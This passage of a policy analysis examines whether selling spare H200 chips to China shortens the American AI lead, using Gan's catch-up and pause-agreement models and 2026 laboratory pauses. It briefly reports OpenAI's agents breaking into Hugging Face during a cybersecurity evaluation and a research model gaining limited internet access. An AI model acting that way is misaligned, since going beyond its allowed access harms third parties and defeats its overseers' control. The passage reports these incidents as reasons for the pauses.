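For a simple answer, let the follower's own research run at a constant speed $a$ and let the leader halt when it is ahead by $G_0$. The gap then shrinks by $a$ plus $\delta$ times whatever is left of it, and reaches zero after

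$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

Here $u$ is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader halts. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, which imply that $u$ is about 3.9 and $\delta$ about 0.13. At first the follower advances 4.9 times as fast as it would through its own research alone. As the gap closes, there is less to copy. By the end the follower relies entirely on its own research, so a leader who is six months ahead can stop for a year before the follower catches up.

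Now suppose that the follower's research compute doubles. Gan uses an elasticity of 1/2, which means that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so $a$ rises by a factor of 1.41 and $u$ falls to 2.76. The catch-up time becomes

$$\frac{\ln(3.76)}{0.132} \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

Doubling the follower's compute therefore cuts the lead by about two months, if nothing else changes. The next table applies the same formula to sales of spare H200s, using the estimates of China's total compute at the end of 2026. It assumes that Chinese developers devote the same share of compute to research as before.

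| Spare H200s sold | China's compute, compared with no sale | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months |
| 880,000 | 1.3 times | 11.1 months |
| 3 million | 2.1 times | 9.8 months |

The loss from the smaller sale depends little on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan proves that a small percentage change in the follower's research speed changes the catch-up time by the same percentage of the lead. That sale, of 880,000 chips, would raise the follower's research speed by about 15 percent, so a leader six months ahead would lose about 0.9 months. Measurements of released models suggest a lead of three to eight months, for which the loss would be about 0.4 to 1.2 months.

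Gan also simulates the full model, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research:

| Follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 months |
| Own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion half as fast | 14.9 months |
| Same compute as the leader, six months behind, no diffusion | 4.4 months |

At an elasticity of 1/2, slowing the follower's research by 25 percent requires cutting its research compute by about 44 percent. That gives the leader 1.5 more months, while halving diffusion gives it 2.9. A government might therefore gain more time by protecting its laboratories' methods and models than by withholding chips, though Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

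The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are illustrative inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Nobody has measured $u$ or $\delta$, and the estimate that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress follows from these two assumed times. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

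The follower in Gan's baseline also looks weaker than China. Its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with less than 2 percent of its compute, whereas China has about a ninth of American compute. If Chinese developers used their compute as well as the leader does, their own research would run at about a third of the leader's speed. Gan's results for more evenly matched rivals then suggest that China would take about eight or nine months to catch up, still assuming a six-month lead. However, several companies share the American compute, while Gan's leader uses all of its compute as a single developer.

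### Compute and a verified agreement

A leader that stops alone has to restart before its follower catches up. If both countries stop, the pause can last longer, provided that each can catch the other cheating. Gan models such an agreement as a game in which each country would most like to advance secretly while the other pauses (valued at 3.2), followed by a pause by both (2.5), a race (1.0), and pausing while the other advances (0.6).

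Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month. If they find it within the response window of $w$ months, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. To make cheating unprofitable, $m$ must be at least $0.383/w$. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so $m$ can be at most about 0.056. An agreement is therefore possible only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

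If the follower breaches the pause and the leader can restart at once, the window is the follower's catch-up time. This starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's AI has improved. It drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which neither country would pay for enough monitoring.

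Chip sales would end the agreement sooner. In this model, adding a third to the follower's compute has the same effect as about two and a half months of growth. If Washington kept selling enough chips to maintain that addition, the agreement would last until about month 16 instead of month 19. A single shipment of the same 880,000 chips would shorten it by only about ten days, because total compute would have grown about ninefold by month 19 and the chips would then add only about 4 percent.

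A follower with as much compute as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the baseline follower. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the two countries couldn't reach an agreement, but they could if that cost were halved.

A stronger leader can also make agreement harder, however. The baseline gives each country half of the control that a race would decide. If the leader expected 60 percent, the follower would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last less than three months. It would last almost 26 months if the leader expected only 45 percent. Withholding chips could lengthen the response window but make the follower less willing to sign.

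In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The United States might similarly offer China older chips as part of a deal. The H200 policy required no promise about AI development, so it used up a possible inducement.

### Whether a longer lead would make AI safer

In Gan's baseline, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29 percent. Also slowing the follower's own research by 25 percent lowers it to 28 percent if the leader still pauses for 12 months, or to 24 percent if the leader extends its pause to use all the extra time. Most of the benefit of slowing the follower therefore depends on whether the leader uses that time.

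Even that benefit assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its most advanced AI, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone from the other country's AI. A lead is worth much less if the follower's AI remains dangerous, because the same 12-month pause then reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent.

People who doubt that a lead would help argue that denying China chips makes it more hostile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the other and leave both less safe. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Chip controls could be such a provocation.

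Hostility can reverse the effect of a lead on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower won't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. Holding the follower back then makes everyone safer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Stafford and others, a wider gap increased the risk when enmity was high. A follower that hates losing and has little chance of winning safely may deploy the technology despite the risk.

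China's behaviour partly supports this argument. The 2025 halt in H20 sales made Beijing more suspicious of American chips, but the later offer of H200s doesn't seem to have earned much trust. The suspicion was also mostly about supply and security, which is quite different from a decision to race to superintelligence.

The other objection is that leaders use their lead to go faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and companies cite competition with China as a reason to avoid safety rules. Abiri adds that the lead they hope to protect is short-lived, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.

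American companies also compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. They would take 69 months if a rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that is best for them jointly. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how domestic competition alone could use up a lead over China.

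A laboratory that slows down alone faces the same problem as a country that does so. Gan finds that its competitors slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Fudan University, in its account of a proposed pause, explains that a company that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind without achieving its safety goals.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

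American laboratories slowed down several times in 2026, which allows a rough test of these arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

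OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on August 18, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* The company began a second pause on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says this pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until October 1.

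Anthropic made the longest delay. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

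| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Model training | – |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

Competition did not prevent these pauses. Both American companies slowed down even after Moonshot's K3 made Chinese models look much closer in July. Each pause with a known length was much shorter than the American lead of three to eight months. A sale that shortened the lead by a month would have left enough room for all of them.

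The pauses also fit the claim that companies use little of a lead for safety. At least two of OpenAI's pauses followed a security failure, and the two whose lengths are known lasted less than a month in total. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were "a good first step" but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. He also thought the companies had not yet used the time to put serious safeguards in place.

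Delaying a training run may barely delay dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, even halving research's share of compute lengthens the 18-month period to only about 22 months, because total compute keeps growing.

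A pause can improve safety in ways other than delaying dangerous AI. Anthropic could use the six weeks to make its computers harder to break into or to find a flaw in its training methods, and either would help even if the next capability arrived only three days late. Nobody outside the company knows yet how it has used the time.

Several laboratories have said they would do more if others did too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, in which the leading laboratories would take part and could show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. More than 1,300 computer scientists have since signed a letter asking the US government to support an international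 effort to develop tools for pacing AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and three other companies agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only joint commitment so far. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

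An extra month of lead would have made little difference to pauses that lasted between 11 days and six weeks. It could matter more if the United States and China negotiated a pause of a year or longer, because each would need enough time to detect a breach by the other and restart its own programme.
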